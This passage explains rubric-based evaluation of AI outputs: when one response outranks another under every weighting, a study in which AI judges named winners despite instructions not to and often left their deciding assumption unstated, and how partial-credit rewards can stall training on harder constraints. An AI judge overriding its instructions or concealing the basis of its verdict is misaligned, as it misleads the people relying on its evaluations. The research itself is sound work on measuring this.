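| Score of A | | | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Score of B | | | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The rubric allows both weightings, so it doesn't settle whether A or B is better. Mean credit gives them equal scores, but weighting the criteria equally is also a choice. The strict score can't rank them either, because both fail. A short answer such as "Walk for free or take the bus; I'd walk" would meet all four criteria, but that doesn't help to choose between A and B. One output ranks higher under every positive weighting only when it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none.

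AI judges often choose a winner even when told not to. Pan and colleagues gave six models the exact verdicts on five criteria and told them to declare no winner when each response was better on something. The models got every clear case right, but named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. Although the instructions forbade majority voting, whenever a model chose the same response in both orders of presentation, it chose the one that met more criteria, in effect scoring by mean credit. Models that reasoned before answering broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. When GPT-6.1 Sol read the full responses under instructions that left the trade-off open, it failed to state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of conflicts.

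Pan and colleagues recommend that evaluators first report the comparisons that come out the same way under every permitted weighting, and then state any assumption they use to decide the rest. In one set of human ratings, such assumptions decided an extra 2.5% of comparisons, but these results disagreed with the raters' overall preferences 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for comparisons that needed no such assumption.

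### Partial credit as a reward

The scoring rule used in training also affects what the model learns to do. Vidgen and colleagues rank agents by the all-or-nothing score, but say that the share of criteria met can be more informative for training because it rewards partial progress. If a model gets an answer fully right 1% of the time and tries each problem eight times, all eight attempts will fail on 92% of the problems, and an all-or-nothing reward gives the model nothing to learn from on those.

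Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found a danger on the other side. In the simplest version of their theory, training pushes the model towards an output with a strength of

probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model meets only the easier of two constraints 40% of the time, both 1% of the time and neither 59% of the time. If each constraint earns half a point, the average reward is 0.21. The push towards each kind of answer is its frequency times the difference between its reward and the average. This gives 0.40 × 0.29 = 0.116 for half-right answers and 0.01 × 0.79 = 0.008 for fully right ones, which is about 15 times weaker. With an all-or-nothing reward, the average is 0.01, and only fully right answers get a positive push. Shang and colleagues prove that half-right answers can stall training for an arbitrarily long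 time if fully right ones are rare enough at the start. Their proof treats outputs as unrelated. If learning to give half-right answers also helps the model give fully right ones, the half-right answers need not stall training.

They tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two were about equally hard, either reward tended to work. There were exceptions, including a pair of unequal constraints that the model learned quickly with partial credit but failed to learn with the all-or-nothing reward. A large gap between the starting success rates is therefore a useful warning sign for partial credit, but a developer may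 still have to try both rewards.
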